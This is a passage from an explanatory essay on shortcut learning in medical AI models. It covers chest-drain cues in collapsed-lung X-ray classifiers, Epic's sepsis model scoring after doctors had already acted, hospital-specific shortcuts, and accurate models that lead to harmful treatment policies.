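A doctor who sees a collapsed lung inserts a drain, which appears in the next X-ray. Like the brake light in the cloned driver's car, the drain predicts the right answer once an expert has acted, but it is missing when the model has to detect the collapsed lung before a doctor does.

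The gap in AUC doesn't prove that the network relied on drains, because untreated collapses may also be smaller and harder to see. A more direct test would be to erase the drain from an image and check whether the network's score falls. Some evidence suggests that a model can avoid the problem. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) built a system that locates the lungs and then also examines the small patches most likely to show a collapse. They report comparable performance on x-rays with and without drains.

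Researchers still use drains to test remedies for shortcuts. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) does so with training sets in which 75% of the collapsed lungs have a drain. The researchers set that percentage themselves, so the study can't show how strongly models in hospitals rely on drains.

### Sepsis scores before and after treatment

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis during a hospital stay. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors give once they suspect an infection.

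In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested the model on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers therefore calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time using the patient's highest score up to a different point.

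| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the doctors' first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The score was no better than guessing before doctors acted. The doctors' orders are the equivalent of the brake light here. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found a similar problem in two county emergency departments, where the alert's median lead time was 0 minutes.

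But traces of treatment don't explain the whole drop, because any model has less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues also tested a simple model that used vital signs and background information but no doctors' orders. Between the last two cut-offs, its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so more than half of the drop in Epic's model might have happened without traces of treatment. Using the highest score may also have lowered the last figure. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria within hours, while the others stayed for a median of 86 hours and so had more chances to get a high score.

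Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits in four health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and still 0.80 to 0.90 before the doctors' first order. Traces of treatment therefore can't account for most of the new model's accuracy. But most alerts are still false, with only 13 to 26% of flagged patients having sepsis at a threshold that catches 60% of cases. Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

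Another test kept the new version's scores hidden from doctors, so the scores couldn't affect treatment. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.89 for the most common research definition of sepsis. Counting only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order didn't lower the AUC, but counting only scores from before the first lactate test lowered it to 0.75. The lactate cut-off also raised a measure of the alerts' precision, which suggests that it changed the mix of patients. The drop in AUC is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on lactate orders.

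The definition creates a harder problem because it counts a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treated counts as not having it. A model could therefore predict this label perfectly and still miss every patient whom doctors miss, because it is partly learning to imitate doctors.

The recorded time of onset can also be late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians who read about eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the recorded onset. A warning four hours before the recorded onset may therefore come three hours after a doctor would have acted. Wong and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also comparing the scores with the doctors' first orders.

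### Shortcuts that differ between hospitals

An X-ray can also reveal which hospital took it, for example through the scanner's characteristics or the markers that staff place in the picture. This helps a model predict disease if some hospitals have sicker patients.

Suppose a network trains on equal numbers of X-rays from two hospitals, and 30% of patients have pneumonia at one and 1% at the other. If it learns only to recognise the hospital, it reaches an AUC of 0.78 across the two. At a third hospital, where every image has the same origin, its AUC is 0.5.

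In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three institutions to test how well networks work outside the hospitals that supplied their training data, and found that performance varied. DeGrave and colleagues (2021) reported that networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays had learned shortcuts and did worse on images from new hospitals.

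Testing at other hospitals exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. Doctors everywhere put drains in collapsed lungs and give antibiotics for suspected sepsis, so a model that relies on signs of these treatments can pass tests at many hospitals. Which scores are counted can matter as much as which hospital is used. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published AUCs for Epic's first model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, and Kamran and colleagues found an even wider range within one hospital by changing the cut-off for which scores to count.

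### How these errors came to light

High accuracy on test data hid all of these problems until someone looked more closely. The cases show that the error occurs in models built for real use, including one that hundreds of hospitals adopted, but not how common it is. Nobody has checked a representative sample of clinical models, and a striking failure is probably easier to publish than an audit that finds no problem.

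Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a less laborious way to search for such errors. They grouped test images by the network's internal activity and compared the groups' error rates. Among the images of collapsed lungs, 84% of those in the low-error group showed a drain, against 17% in the high-error group. On a set of bone X-rays, however, the groups didn't match the subtypes already known to be hard or easy. A person still has to look at the groups to work out what distinguishes them.

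### Accurate predictions that cause harm

If a hospital had used the unrepaired pneumonia model, more asthmatic patients would have died despite low predicted risks, and the model's accuracy would have fallen. In other cases, a harmful policy makes the model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours are expected to die sooner, so they lose the treatment, although they are the ones who benefit from it.

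With made-up figures and equal numbers of both tumour types, six-month survival might change like this:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 20% |
| All patients | 50% | 40% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Ten more patients in every hundred die within six months, yet the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. The model correctly predicted survival under the old policy, but the hospital acted as if it had also predicted what would happen without radiotherapy.

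Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever a hospital used to treat everyone, the treatment helps every group at least a little, and the new policy reserves it for patients with a good prognosis. The proof covers a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature. The opposite can happen where nobody used to get the treatment and the hospital starts giving it to high-risk patients. If a sepsis alarm leads doctors to treat patients in time to prevent sepsis, its correct warnings look like false alarms and its measured accuracy falls.

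In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check, which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, would reveal a change. The model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them now survive. The usual response is to retrain the model on recent data. The retrained model would correctly predict 20%, and these patients would seem even less worth treating.
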